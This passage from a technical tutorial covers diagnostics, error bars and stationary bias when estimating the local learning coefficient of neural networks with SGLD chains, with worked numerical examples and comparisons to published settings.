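In flat directions, the squared distance from w\* grows at nearly the same rate in every chain. With 2.65 million mostly flat directions, the chains' distances would agree to within about 0.1%, and ordinary R-hat would be 1.00. Split R-hat would be about 2, because the first half of each chain is closer to w\* than the second. This result alone is no reason to reject the estimate, but it means that agreement between the losses is not evidence that the chains have explored the localized posterior.

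**Displacements along a few fixed directions** are measured by choosing some random directions before the run and recording how far each chain moves along them. Unlike the total distance, these displacements have a sign, so they can distinguish chains that move in different directions. If the loss is flat in most directions, a random direction is made up mostly of flat ones. A direction in which the loss is known to curve gently is more informative, when one is available.

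### One chain that disagrees

Suppose seven of eight chains give estimates near 100 and the eighth gives 40. The average is about 92.5 with the eighth chain and about 100 without it. Someone who expected 100 will be tempted to call the eighth chain a failure, so researchers should set the rules for excluding chains before they see the estimates.

A chain whose loss becomes infinite or NaN has to be left out of the average, but its failure suggests that the step size ε may be too large for all the chains. The safest response is to lower ε and rerun every chain, because replacing only the failed one would select for runs that happened to avoid the unstable region. Lau and colleagues report that some of their deep linear network experiments failed because chains were "blowing up", and that low acceptance rates in others hinted at instability. An average over the surviving experiments may not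 represent the networks on which the sampler failed.

If the outlying chain's values are all finite and its raw losses differ from those of the other chains on the same examples, it has probably reached another region. The user can then decide how many more chains to run before starting them, and keep the results from both sets.

An average over the localized posterior should include that region in proportion to its probability, which eight short chains measure poorly. The LLC of w*, however, concerns only the neighbourhood of w*, so a user who wants the LLC could exclude any chain that crosses a limit set in advance, such as a full-data loss clearly below the baseline. In either case, the report should give every chain's estimate, the average with and without the excluded chains, and the reason for each exclusion.

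The absence of outliers is also weak evidence. If one chain in eight strays on average, there is still a 34% chance that none stray in a run of eight chains, and a 59% chance in a run of four.

### Errors that all chains share

R-hat depends only on differences between losses, so adding the same constant to every loss leaves it unchanged. It therefore cannot detect an error in a shared baseline, even one that shifts the estimate by hundreds. It also cannot detect that w* is not a minimum or that the code injects too much noise, because both problems affect every chain alike.

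Chains normally share their stationary bias too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that this bias likely depends on ε, which is usually the same for all chains in a run. Eight long runs of the toy chain on u² would agree on its biased value of 0.526, giving an R-hat of 1.00.

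## How many draws and chains give a usable error bar?

Even if every chain has settled, λ̂ is an average over finitely many correlated draws. An error bar shows how much λ̂ would typically change if someone reran the same chains with new random numbers. It doesn't include the stationary bias or the error from stopping too early. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that plain SGLD with too large a step size might give plausible but inaccurate results without obvious warning signs. The error bar could still be small in that case.

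### From correlated draws to an error bar

The factor that corrects for autocorrelation in Geweke's test is called the integrated autocorrelation time, τ. With ρₖ for the correlation between losses recorded k steps apart, it is

τ = 1 + 2 · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

For independent draws, τ is 1. In a long, settled chain, N draws have an effective sample size of

ESS = N/τ

The Monte Carlo standard error is the typical random error of the average loss. It equals s/√ESS, where s is the standard deviation of the recorded losses. Since λ̂ multiplies the average loss by nβ,

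standard error of λ̂ = nβ · s/√ESS

An approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors to each side.

In the toy chain on u² with r = 0.9, displacements k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9^k. The loss depends on the square of the displacement, so its autocorrelation is 0.81^k, and

τ = (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.5

This makes 1,500 draws equivalent to about 157 independent ones. The loss has a standard deviation of 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, so its average over the draws has a standard error of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying by nβ = 10⁴ gives an error bar of 0.059 on a learning coefficient estimate of 0.526.

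The scaled excess loss has a variance of about λ, so without observation noise, a standard error of e requires about λτ/e² draws across all chains. With τ = 9.5, a standard error of 1% of λ requires about 190,000 draws for λ = 1/2 but only about 95 for λ = 1,000, because the fluctuations are much smaller relative to λ when λ is large.

A few slow directions can greatly increase these numbers. Each settled direction with a negligible pull contributes the same variance to the scaled loss, so τ for the whole network is the average of τ over its directions. If 990 directions have r = 0.9 and ten have r = 0.99999, those ten raise τ from 9.5 to about 1,000.

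### Estimating the autocorrelation time

In practice, τ has to come from the recorded losses. The batch-means method cuts the chain into consecutive blocks of b draws and averages each block (these batches have nothing to do with mini-batches). If the blocks are much longer than τ, their averages are nearly independent, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of blocks. The corresponding estimate of τ is

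τ̂ = b × variance of the block averages / variance of the draws

The other common method estimates ρₖ at each lag and adds up the estimates. The sum has to stop early because the usual estimates always add up to −1/2 over all lags, which would make τ̂ zero. Charles Geyer's rule, for example, adds the autocorrelations in neighbouring pairs and stops at the first pair whose sum is not positive.

Both methods overestimate the ESS if the chain is too short. They measure fluctuations around the chain's own average, but a fluctuation that lasts longer than the chain shifts that average, so subtracting the average removes most of the fluctuation.

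This error can be large with batch means, because block averages can't vary much more than the draws themselves, so τ̂ can't be much larger than b. With 30 blocks of 50 draws, the reported ESS is always at least 29. But in a direction with r = 0.999, τ is about 1,000, and 1,500 draws from a settled chain give only about as much information as two independent draws. The batch-means error bar would then be about a fifth of the correct size.

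One check is to compare the ESS of half the retained draws with the ESS of all of them. If the chain is long enough, the ESS should roughly double. If it grows much less, τ̂ is still increasing with chain length, and the error bar is probably too small. A chain much shorter than the timescale of its slowest fluctuations can still pass this check.

### Why observation noise can raise the ESS

Noise from independently drawn mini-batches adds to the variance of the recorded losses but not to the correlation between different steps. If the movement of the weights has variance W and the noise has variance v, both in units of the squared estimate, each autocorrelation shrinks by a factor of W/(W + v). The recorded trace then has

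τ_recorded = 1 + (τ − 1) · W/(W + v)

and the standard error of λ̂ is

√( (Wτ + v)/N )

In the earlier example, λ = 1,000, the mini-batch size is 500, nβ = 72,400 and v is about 105,000. Suppose every direction has r = 0.9 and the chain provides 1,500 draws.

| | τ | ESS | Standard error of λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data losses | 9.5 | 157 | 2.5 |
| Mini-batch losses | 1.08 | about 1,390 | 8.7 |

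The noise multiplies the ESS by almost nine but also more than triples the error bar. A high ESS therefore doesn't prove that the weights are mixing quickly, and the standard error is more useful to report.

The error bar in this example is at least correct. It would usually be too small if every direction had r = 0.999 instead. The recorded autocorrelation at short lags would then be about 0.009, which is smaller than the random error of about 0.026 in its estimate from 1,500 draws. Geyer's rule would therefore usually stop after a few lags and give an ESS close to 1,500. The resulting error bar would be about 8, but the correct one is about 23.

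Subtracting the noise variance from the total variance before calculating the autocorrelations removes this distortion, if the user has measured it with repeated readings, as Cai does. But with noise this strong, the corrected autocorrelations are very uncertain. Computing the loss on the full dataset at selected steps gives a clearer result.

### Error bars from the spread of chain means

The spread of the chains' estimates gives an error bar without estimating τ. If the estimates from C chains have standard deviation s_c, their average has a standard error of s_c/√C. With few chains, s_c is uncertain, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier from the t-distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom, which is larger than the usual 1.96.

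| Chains | t-quantile | 95% interval around the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ± 8.98 s_c |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 2.48 s_c |
| 4 | 3.18 | ± 1.59 s_c |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 1.24 s_c |
| 8 | 2.36 | ± 0.84 s_c |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 0.72 s_c |

Suppose eight chains give estimates of 98, 103, 101, 95, 104, 99, 102 and 98. Their average is 100 and their standard deviation is 3.0, so the interval is 100 ± 2.5. The first four chains alone average 99.25 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives 99.3 ± 5.6.

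Comparing this error bar with the one from the ESS is also a convergence diagnostic. For λ = 100, the scaled loss has a standard deviation of about 10 within a chain. If the ESS computed from autocorrelations within the chains is 157 per chain, the chain estimates should have a standard deviation of 10/√157 ≈ 0.8. The eight estimates above have a standard deviation of 3.0, so each chain is equivalent to only about 11 independent draws. The chains probably contain slow fluctuations that the autocorrelation estimates missed.

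With eight settled chains, the observed standard deviation should usually be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the predicted one, and with four chains between 0.3 and 1.8 times. If it is well above that range, the chain spread gives the safer error bar. The ESS that Vehtari and colleagues recommend also accounts for the variance between chains, so it falls when that variance is large.

If all the chains underestimate the coefficient by a similar amount, neither error bar will show it. For the earlier network with 300 fast and 300 slow directions, eight chains of 4,000 steps would give an interval of roughly 159 ± 1, although the estimate eventually settles at 300.

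The spread also leaves out observation noise if all chains use the same mini-batches in the same order. The noise then moves all the estimates up or down together, so adding chains doesn't reveal it or average it out. In the λ = 1,000 example above, this shared error would be about 8 for chains of 1,500 draws. Giving each chain its own random order avoids the problem.

### The error in the baseline loss

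Chains that share a baseline also share its error, so their spread doesn't show it. If the baseline is the average loss at w* over K independent mini-batches, and the mini-batch losses have a standard deviation of σ, then

baseline error of λ̂ = nβ · σ/√K

With nβ = 30, σ = 0.05 and ten mini-batches, this is 30 × 0.05/√10 ≈ 0.47.

The first version of devinterp also uses ten mini-batches for the baseline by default, and it computes the average loss from 1,000 mini-batches (100 draws from each of ten chains). Observation noise therefore contributes about 0.05 to the error of the average, a tenth of the baseline error.

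The baseline error is independent of the random error in the chains, so the two combine as

total standard error = √( chain error² + baseline error² )

For λ = 3 and r = 0.9, 1,000 draws from settled chains have a standard error of about 0.18. Including the baseline raises it to 0.51, so an error bar from the chains alone would be almost three times too small. For λ = 100, the chain error is about 0.98, and including the baseline raises it only slightly, to 1.09.

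The simplest remedy is to compute the baseline on the full dataset, which is needed only once per checkpoint. If a full pass takes too much compute, the user can evaluate w* on the same mini-batch as the chain at every retained draw and average the differences. This adds one loss computation per draw but also reduces the observation noise, because an unusually hard mini-batch raises both losses and much of its effect cancels while the chain is close to w*.

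A different loss removes the problem. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model. This loss is exactly zero at the checkpoint on any mini-batch, so the baseline has no error and the checkpoint is always a minimum. However, the estimate then describes how tightly the model's current predictions, rather than the training data, constrain the weights.

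### Many short chains or a few long ones?

Statisticians have long disagreed about how to divide a fixed number of steps among chains. In 1992 *Statistical Science* published Geyer's paper in favour of one long run alongside Gelman and Rubin's in favour of several runs from widely spread starting points. A long run needs only one burn-in and has more time to reach parts of the distribution that the chain is slow to explore. Several runs can reveal that a chain that looks settled still depends on where it started.

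LLC chains all start at w*, so running several of them loses much of the benefit that Gelman and Rubin intended. Multiple chains still show the spread between chains, which a single run cannot, and they can run in parallel.

The penalty for repeated burn-in can be moderate. The table compares ways to divide 32,000 steps in the earlier example, which has 2,000 directions with r = 0.999 and a settled estimate of 1,000. It leaves out observation noise.

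| Chains × steps | Discarded per chain | Draws kept in total | Expected shortfall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32,000 | 2,500 | 29,500 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| 4 × 8,000 | 2,500 | 22,000 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| 8 × 4,000 | 2,500 | 12,000 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 32 × 1,000 | 500 | 16,000 | 233 | 3.5 |

Eight chains keep less than half as many draws as one long chain, but their standard error is only 30% larger. Neighbouring draws in the long chain are so strongly correlated that many add little information.

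The last row has the smallest error bar and by far the worst estimate. Its 95% interval would be about 767 ± 7. Ten times as many chains of the same length would narrow the interval to 767 ± 2, still far from 1,000, because more chains reduce the random error but not the error from stopping them early.

*For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) explains that more chains shorten the sampling phase needed for a given precision. On some problems, they can also shorten the burn-in if the chains pool information to tune the sampler. LLC chains that run with fixed settings don't get this shorter burn-in.

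Burn-in adds up quickly across multiple chains, as an example from medical statistics shows. *An interpretable semiparametric Bayesian machine learning model for high-dimensional circulating epigenetic signatures* (2026) compares one chain of 7,000 iterations with ten chains of 700, each with 200 iterations of burn-in. Burn-in takes up 2,000 of the ten chains' 7,000 iterations. Using 10, 20 or 50 longer chains, of 3,000 iterations each, did little to improve variable selection or prediction.

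It makes sense to choose the chain length before the number of chains, by doubling the length until the LLC estimate stops changing. Four chains are enough for a rough error bar, and eight give one about half as wide. If the error bar is still too wide, adding more chains of the same length will narrow it.

Longer chains are often practical. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout a training run in roughly one hour on a TPU, using eight chains of 4,000 steps at each checkpoint. Chains four times as long would take about four hours.

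### What software and recent papers report

Published settings range from two chains to ten, and the uncertainties reported with them measure different things.

| Source | Chains | Length of each chain | Uncertainty or diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, devinterp 1 defaults | 10 | 100 draws, no burn-in | Standard deviation across chains or draws |
| Timaeus, devinterp 2.0 example | 4 | 200 draws | One estimate per chain and all losses |
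| Carroll and colleagues | 8 | 4,000 steps, 2,500 of them discarded | Sweep for step sizes that leave the estimate unchanged |
| *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* | 2 | Not stated | 95% intervals |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* | 3 | 100 steps of burn-in, then 600 draws | Standard deviation across 100 training seeds |
| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* | 5 | 6,000 steps | Standard deviation across 25 training seeds |

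Neither devinterp page lists R-hat or ESS among the outputs. Dividing the first version's standard deviation across chains, s_c, by √10 gives the standard error for the default ten chains. The standard deviation across draws describes fluctuations within a chain and can't be used as an error bar without the ESS. Version 2.0 returns enough information for a user to calculate R-hat, the ESS and both error bars.

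The physics paper uses the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which makes long moves through the weights and typically produces less correlated draws than SGLD. Its loss uses a fixed set of 256 points, so there is no observation noise. The paper doesn't explain how it calculates its 95% intervals. If they came only from the spread of the two chains, the standard error would have to be multiplied by 12.7.

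*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports the number of draws but no ESS. It uses ε = 10⁻⁴, nβ = 30 and γ = 5. If ε follows the convention used here, a direction with curvature 1 has an autocorrelation time of about 570 steps, so each chain's 600 draws span only about one autocorrelation time. The direction also needs about 1,300 steps to settle, nearly twice the length of the whole chain. The paper does caution that absolute LLC values depend on the estimator, and it focuses on comparisons made with the same settings.

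For reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses five chains "instead of the standard 4", because the chain averages vary more than in supervised learning. Going from four chains to five narrows the 95% interval by about 22% for a given s_c.

### Chains and training seeds answer different questions

The spread across chains shows how precisely a sampler has measured one trained network. A training seed sets the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights, so the spread across seeds shows how much the estimate varies between networks trained in the same way. It also includes some of the sampler's random error:

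variance across seeds = variance between networks + average of s_c²/C

The reinforcement-learning paper, for instance, reports an LLC of 28.4 ± 5.7 in the first phase of training, across 25 seeds. The 5.7 is a standard deviation, so the variance across seeds is about 32. If the chain estimates for each network had a standard deviation of 6, averaging five chains would contribute 36/5 = 7.2 to that variance. The standard deviation across the networks themselves would then be about 5. Without the standard deviation across chains, readers can't tell how much of the 5.7 comes from the sampler.

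The right error bar depends on the claim. A claim that the LLC usually falls during a certain kind of training needs many seeds, and the standard error of the average over seeds already includes the independent random errors of the chains. A claim that one particular network's LLC fell between two checkpoints needs error bars from the chains at both checkpoints. If each estimate has an independent standard error of 2, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so a fall of 4 could easily be chance.

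## What bias remains once a chain has settled?

A settled chain still has a stationary bias, which comes from the finite step size (discretization error) and from mini-batch noise in the gradient. Around a parabolic minimum, both make the chain sample too wide a distribution, so the estimate is too high.

### The bias in one direction

The size of the bias follows from the SGLD update. Take a direction with loss (h/2)u² and leave out the pull towards w*. With exact gradients, each step multiplies u by r = 1 − a before adding noise, where

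a = (ε/2) nβh

Suppose the gradients of single examples have variance s² in this direction. The average over a mini-batch of m examples then has variance s²/m. The update multiplies the gradient by (ε/2)nβ, so mini-batches add a variance of (ε/2)²(nβ)²s²/m to the injected ε. The total noise variance per step is

ε(1 + κ), with κ = ε(nβ)²s²/(4m)

κ is the ratio of mini-batch noise to injected noise. As before, dividing the noise variance per step by 1 − r² gives the stationary variance. Multiplying that by nβ · h/2 gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

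½ · (1 + κ) / (1 − a/2)

The localized posterior gives ½. The numerator contains the effect of mini-batch noise and the denominator the effect of finite steps.

For the toy chain on u², a = 0.1 and κ = 0, so the contribution is 0.5/0.95 = 0.5263. This matches Cai's exact value to four decimal places. Cai's simulations gave 0.5275, with a standard deviation of 0.0061 over five trials. At twice the step size, the formula gives 0.5556 and the simulations gave 0.5549.

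At a = 1, each step takes the chain exactly to the minimum before adding fresh noise. Successive draws are then independent, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws and R-hat is close to 1. But the contribution is 1 instead of ½, so the chain passes the usual checks even though its estimate is twice what it should be.

### Two cases with the same step

The mini-batch part depends on s². For a log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, s² is close to h if the model is well specified, meaning that its predicted probabilities match those that generated the data. In that case

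κ ≈ a · nβ/(2m)

The table compares two values of nβ for mini-batches of 1,024 and a = 0.1. The larger value is n/log n for a million examples.

| | nβ = 30 | nβ ≈ 72,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch noise relative to injected noise (κ) | 0.0015 | 3.5 |
| Inflation from mini-batch noise | 0.15% | 350% |
| Inflation from finite steps | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Contribution, instead of 0.5 | 0.527 | 2.39 |

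Mini-batch noise hardly matters at nβ = 30, but at nβ = n/log n it contributes to a nearly fivefold inflation of the estimate, even though the chain moves the same fraction of the way to the minimum at each step in both cases. Reducing the noise contribution to 1% would require either a step size about 350 times smaller or mini-batches of about 362,000 examples.

When steps are small, their finite size inflates the contribution by a/2, and mini-batch noise inflates it by (a/2) · nβ/m, where m is the batch size. Mini-batch noise therefore adds more bias than step size when nβ exceeds m. With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for deep linear networks, nβ is about 145 times m. The default nβ in devinterp is smaller than m, and for batches of 500 the noise adds about a sixth as much bias as the step size.

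The assumption that s² is close to h can fail in either direction. For a squared-error loss whose residuals have variance σ², s² is 2σ²h, so the noise part depends on how noisy the targets are. If a network fits every training example exactly, each example's gradient at w* is zero, so s² is also zero.

### Estimating the bias before a run

A network's directions have different curvatures, and the steep ones have the largest a and therefore the largest relative bias. For small steps, adding up the discretization part over all directions gives

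ε · nβ · (sum of the curvatures) / 8

The noise part adds up to

ε · (nβ)² · |g|² / 8

where |g|² is the average squared norm of the mini-batch gradient at w*. At a minimum this norm is pure mini-batch noise, and a user can measure it with a few dozen mini-batches before starting the chain. This formula doesn't need s² to be close to h. It overstates the noise part for short chains, because directions that have not settled show only some of their bias.

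A gradient norm of 1 would add about 33 to the estimate with the settings from the deep linear network example (ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, nβ = 72,400), but only about 0.006 with those of Carroll and colleagues (ε = 5 × 10⁻⁵, nβ = 30).

### Why u²v² has no such formula

The calculation for a parabola works because a is the same everywhere. For u²v², a = εnβv², so it changes as the chain moves along the v axis. In Cai's toy experiment, εnβ is 0.1 and the pull corresponds to a standard deviation of 2. This makes a equal to 0.1 at v = 1 and 1.6 at v = 4, two standard deviations out, which is close to the limit of 2 at which the update becomes unstable.

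Cai shows where the algebra breaks down. Squaring the update for u and averaging over the long run gives, for a centred pull and up to very small terms,

nβ · E[u²v²] ≈ ½ − (γ/2) · E[u²] + (ε/2)(nβ)² · E[u²v⁴]

E is the chain's long-run average, and the left side is the expected estimate. On the right, the second term is the shortfall due to the pull, which remains even with exact sampling, and the third is the direct effect of finite steps. Evaluating the third term requires the average of u²v⁴, but the corresponding equation for that average contains still higher powers of u and v, and so on without end. For a parabola, the equation for the average of u² contains no other averages, so it can be solved directly.

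Cai therefore had to measure the effect of the step size, using five chains of 100,000 steps at each setting. The localized posterior gives 0.43.

| ε | Average estimate | Standard deviation across chains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.31 | 0.80 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.57 | 0.14 |

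The first row comes from the nearly frozen chains described earlier, which started above the minimum. From the second row on, the estimate rises with the step size and passes 0.43 without levelling off. The low values are probably due to chains that explored too little and the high ones to the finite step size, but the spread across chains is too large to show exactly where the cause changes. Cai chose ε = 10⁻⁵ because the estimates varied least there, and calls it an operating point rather than a certificate of convergence.

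Cai classes the chains in the last row as numerically divergent, even though their estimate of 0.57 is not far from the true LLC of 0.5. Their variance-based estimate averaged 9.4 with a standard deviation of 17, so the loss must have made occasional large jumps that barely changed its average.

### What the general theory covers

One way to remove the bias is to let the step size shrink to zero during the run, as Welling and Teh originally proposed. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) proves that averages over such a chain converge to the correct values and that their errors follow a central limit theorem. However, the error shrinks at best in proportion to the number of steps to the power −1/3, compared with −1/2 for ordinary MCMC averages. Making the error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100 times. According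 to the paper, this slowdown comes from the shrinking steps, not the mini-batches.

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, study SGLD with the fixed step sizes used in practice. They derive the long-run bias as a function of the step size and the variance of the gradient, and bound the bias and variance of finite runs. They also modify SGLD to remove the part of the bias due to gradient noise, to first order in the step size.

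In a single parabolic direction, one way to get this effect is to inject less noise, so that the injected and mini-batch noise together have variance ε. This is possible only when κ is below 1. In the case with nβ ≈ 72,400, the mini-batch noise alone has 3.5 times the intended variance, so the chain would spread too widely even with no injected noise.

These results don't carry over directly to neural networks. Both papers assume the limit on gradient growth, which Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate. Other analyses assume strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Degenerate minima have flat directions, and u²v² isn't convex at all, because it is zero at (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 1/16 halfway between them. The pull towards w* adds some curvature everywhere, but with a typical γ this pull is too weak to make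 a network's loss convex.

### When SGLD turns into SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, is the SGLD update without the injected noise. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, show that the two can become almost the same algorithm when the step size is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, which they describe as current practice. In the notation used here, a then stays constant while κ grows with the dataset, so the injected noise is a shrinking share of the total noise. In the example with nβ ≈ 72,400, it is already only 22%.

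The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is small if a small movement of probability turns one into the other. As the number of examples N grows, the distance between SGLD and SGD shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the distance between SGLD and the posterior does not go to zero in an example of Bayesian linear regression.

Their experiments agree with this. For a logistic regression with two weights, they varied N from 100 to 100,000 and measured how far the chain's average weights were from the peak of the posterior. With full gradients, this distance fell in proportion to 1/N, but for SGLD and SGD it levelled off. The proofs require every example's loss to be convex and the total loss to be strongly convex, with curvature that grows in proportion to N in every direction. A degenerate minimum violates the last condition, because only the pull acts in its flat directions. But the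 mechanism doesn't depend on convexity, since it comes from the relative size of two noise terms in the update.

Their positive result for full gradients is also weaker for LLC estimation than it looks. The posterior narrows as N grows, so the Wasserstein distance can shrink even if the chain's distribution stays too wide by a fixed percentage. The LLC estimate multiplies the excess loss by nβ, so it depends on that percentage. A full-gradient chain with a = 0.1 overestimates a parabolic direction's contribution by 5.3% at every nβ.

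### Control variates

Brosse and colleagues analyse a remedy that uses control variates, known quantities whose errors resemble those of the quantity to be estimated. The chain computes the gradient of each mini-batch twice, at its current weights and at a fixed reference point near the minimum. For an LLC chain the obvious reference point is w*, and the corrected gradient is

∇L_m(w) − ∇L_m(w*) + ∇L(w*)

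The last term is the gradient on the full dataset. It is zero at a minimum; otherwise, computing it takes one pass through the data before the run. The corrected gradient still equals the full gradient on average. If a mini-batch pulls the weights in the same direction at both points, the subtraction cancels that shared pull.

On a parabola, control variates remove s² completely. The remaining noise comes from differences in curvature between mini-batches. If the standard deviation of the curvature across single examples is c times its mean, the a/2 in the denominator becomes (a/2)(1 + c²/m). For c = 1 and m = 1,024, the change is about 0.1%, and it doesn't grow with nβ. Brosse and colleagues confirmed on a dataset of forest cover types that the variance of the scaled gradient grew as N² for SGLD but only as N with control variates. For large N, SGLD predicted held-out data about as well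 as SGD did, and both did worse than the corrected sampler.

The correction is convenient for LLC estimation because w* is already known, whereas other uses of SGLD first have to search for the peak of the posterior. It roughly doubles the compute per step. It works well only while the chain stays close enough to w* that the same mini-batch has similar gradients at both points. If the noise at the two points has the same variance but a correlation below ½, the subtraction adds noise. The correlation could fall that low if the chain moves far along flat directions, so it is worth comparing the variance of the corrected and plain gradients late in the run.

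### Does a smaller batch save anything?

Smaller mini-batches make each step cheaper, but the extra noise has to be offset with a smaller ε and therefore more steps. For a small relative bias b in a parabolic direction with s² = h, a full-gradient chain can use a = 2b. A mini-batch chain needs a = 2b/(1 + nβ/m). The number of steps to settle is proportional to 1/a, so the number of examples processed is proportional to

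- n with full gradients
- m + nβ with mini-batches much smaller than the dataset

With a million examples, batches of 1,024 and nβ = 30, mini-batches reduce the work by a factor of about 950. At nβ = n/log n, the factor is at most log n, or about 14, however small the batches are. Once the batch size m is well below nβ, reducing it further saves almost no work.

Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, reach a conclusion more favourable to SGLD. They calculate the computation needed to estimate an average to a given absolute accuracy, and conclude that full gradients can require less only when both the dataset and the batches are small. In one experiment, they estimated the average of x² under a Gaussian posterior to within 0.001. With 100 data points, SGLD with batches of 20 needed about nine times as much computation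 as full gradients, but with 100,000 points it needed about 75 times less.

However, an accuracy of 0.001 is far too coarse for an LLC estimate, which has to measure how much the width of that posterior contributes to the average of x². With 100,000 points, that contribution is only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The theorems also assume that the averaged function changes at a bounded rate, which even a parabolic loss does not, and that the drift from every example contracts distances between weights. The second assumption generally fails for a network, because each example usually doesn't constrain all of the weights.

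### Repeating the run with smaller steps and larger batches

Without a theorem that applies, a user can measure the bias by changing the settings that cause it.

1. Run the chains at step size ε and batch size m.
2. Run them again at ε/2, with twice as many steps and twice the burn-in.
3. Run them a third time at ε with batches of 2m. The number of steps can stay the same, because the batch size doesn't affect how quickly the chain settles.

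All three runs need the same nβ, γ and baseline. Users of devinterp should set nβ explicitly, because the default depends on the batch size. Increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the default nβ from about 148 to 269, so the two runs would sample different distributions.

The second chain takes twice as many steps so that it moves about as far along slow and flat directions as the first, which lets the comparison isolate the stationary bias. Without the extra steps, a lower estimate could mean only that the second chain had settled less.

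For example, the correct estimate is 1,000 for 2,000 parabolic directions with a = 0.1, nβ = 2,048, m = 1,024 and s² = h.

| Step size | Batch size | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1,024 | 1,158 |
| ε/2 | 1,024 | 1,077 |
| ε/4 | 1,024 | 1,038 |
| ε | 2,048 | 1,105 |

The first halving lowers the estimate by 81 and the second by 39. Because the change roughly halves each time, the bias is nearly proportional to ε and extrapolation to zero is reasonable:

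extrapolated estimate = 2 × (estimate at the smaller step) − (estimate at the larger step)

The first two rows give 996, and the second and third give 999. Doubling the batch size halves the noise part and lowers the estimate by 53, so mini-batch noise accounts for about 105 of the original excess of 158. A larger batch or control variates would therefore help more here than if discretization were the main cause.

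If the changes don't shrink by about half, the steps are still too large for a straight-line extrapolation, and ε should be halved again. If the estimate rises when ε is halved, the parabolic formula doesn't explain the increase. It may be due to random error, or the chains at the two step sizes may have ended up in different regions.

Extrapolation also magnifies random error. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of 10, their difference has a standard error of 14 and the extrapolated value has one of 22. A bias smaller than the error bar of the difference will go unnoticed.

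Majka and colleagues reduce this problem by coupling the two runs so that they share random numbers. For every two steps of the small-step chain, each with injected noise of variance ε/2, the large-step chain takes one step using the sum of the two noise draws, which has variance ε. Both chains then follow almost the same path. In the toy chain with a = 0.1, coupling reduces the standard deviation of the difference between the two losses to about a thirtieth of its uncoupled value. Majka and colleagues halve the step size until the average squared distance between the paired chains falls below a limit, but the difference in average loss is more relevant for the LLC. Coupling may help less in a real network, because mini-batch noise and a non-convex loss can drive the two paths apart.

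### What a plateau across step sizes can miss

Carroll and colleagues varied both nβ and the step size ε when they looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays level. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short.

They ended up using nβ = 30. If n is the 153.6 million sequences seen in training, n/log n would be about 8.1 million. With batches of 1,024 and s² = h, setting nβ to 8.1 million would make mini-batch noise cause about 8,000 times as much bias as finite steps. At nβ = 30, mini-batch noise causes only 3% as much bias as finite steps. Finite steps inflate a direction's contribution by more than 5% only if its curvature exceeds about 130. However, choosing the largest acceptable ε puts the chain at the end of the plateau where stationary bias begins to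 appear.

The localized posterior doesn't depend on the step size ε, so if two step sizes give clearly different estimates, at least one estimate is wrong. But the estimates can also be wrong at every step size on a plateau.

This can happen when some directions don't settle at any of the step sizes tried. Suppose a rises from 0.003 to 0.03 in 300 directions as ε increases tenfold, and 300 other directions have curvatures 10,000 times smaller. With exact gradients and draws from steps 2,500 to 4,000, the expected estimate rises only from 150.5 to 155 over that range. This would look like a good plateau on a plot with a logarithmic ε axis, but the settled value is 300. Running every chain much longer would reveal the unsettled directions, but trying more step sizes in the same range would not.

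Errors that don't depend on the step size, such as a wrong baseline or a slope at w*, also leave a plateau intact. The coding error that doubles the variance of the injected noise does too. With that error, the toy chain's estimate approaches 1 instead of ½ as ε goes to zero, so both the plateau and the extrapolation would appear to support twice the correct value.

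## How can the draws be tested against the intended distribution?

If a coding error doubles the variance of the injected noise, every chain settles at the same wrong value, with a level trace and an R-hat near 1. Detecting such an error requires comparing the draws with the localized posterior itself.

The normalising constant of that distribution is unknown, but the checks below don't need it. They use only the function

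U(w) = nβ L(w) + (γ/2)|w − w*|²

and its gradient, ∇U(w) = nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*). The localized posterior has density π(w) proportional to exp(−U(w)). Unless a source is named, the numerical examples are calculations from the SGLD update.

### The MALA acceptance probability

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) proposes a move from w to w′ using the SGLD update with exact gradients. It accepts the move with probability

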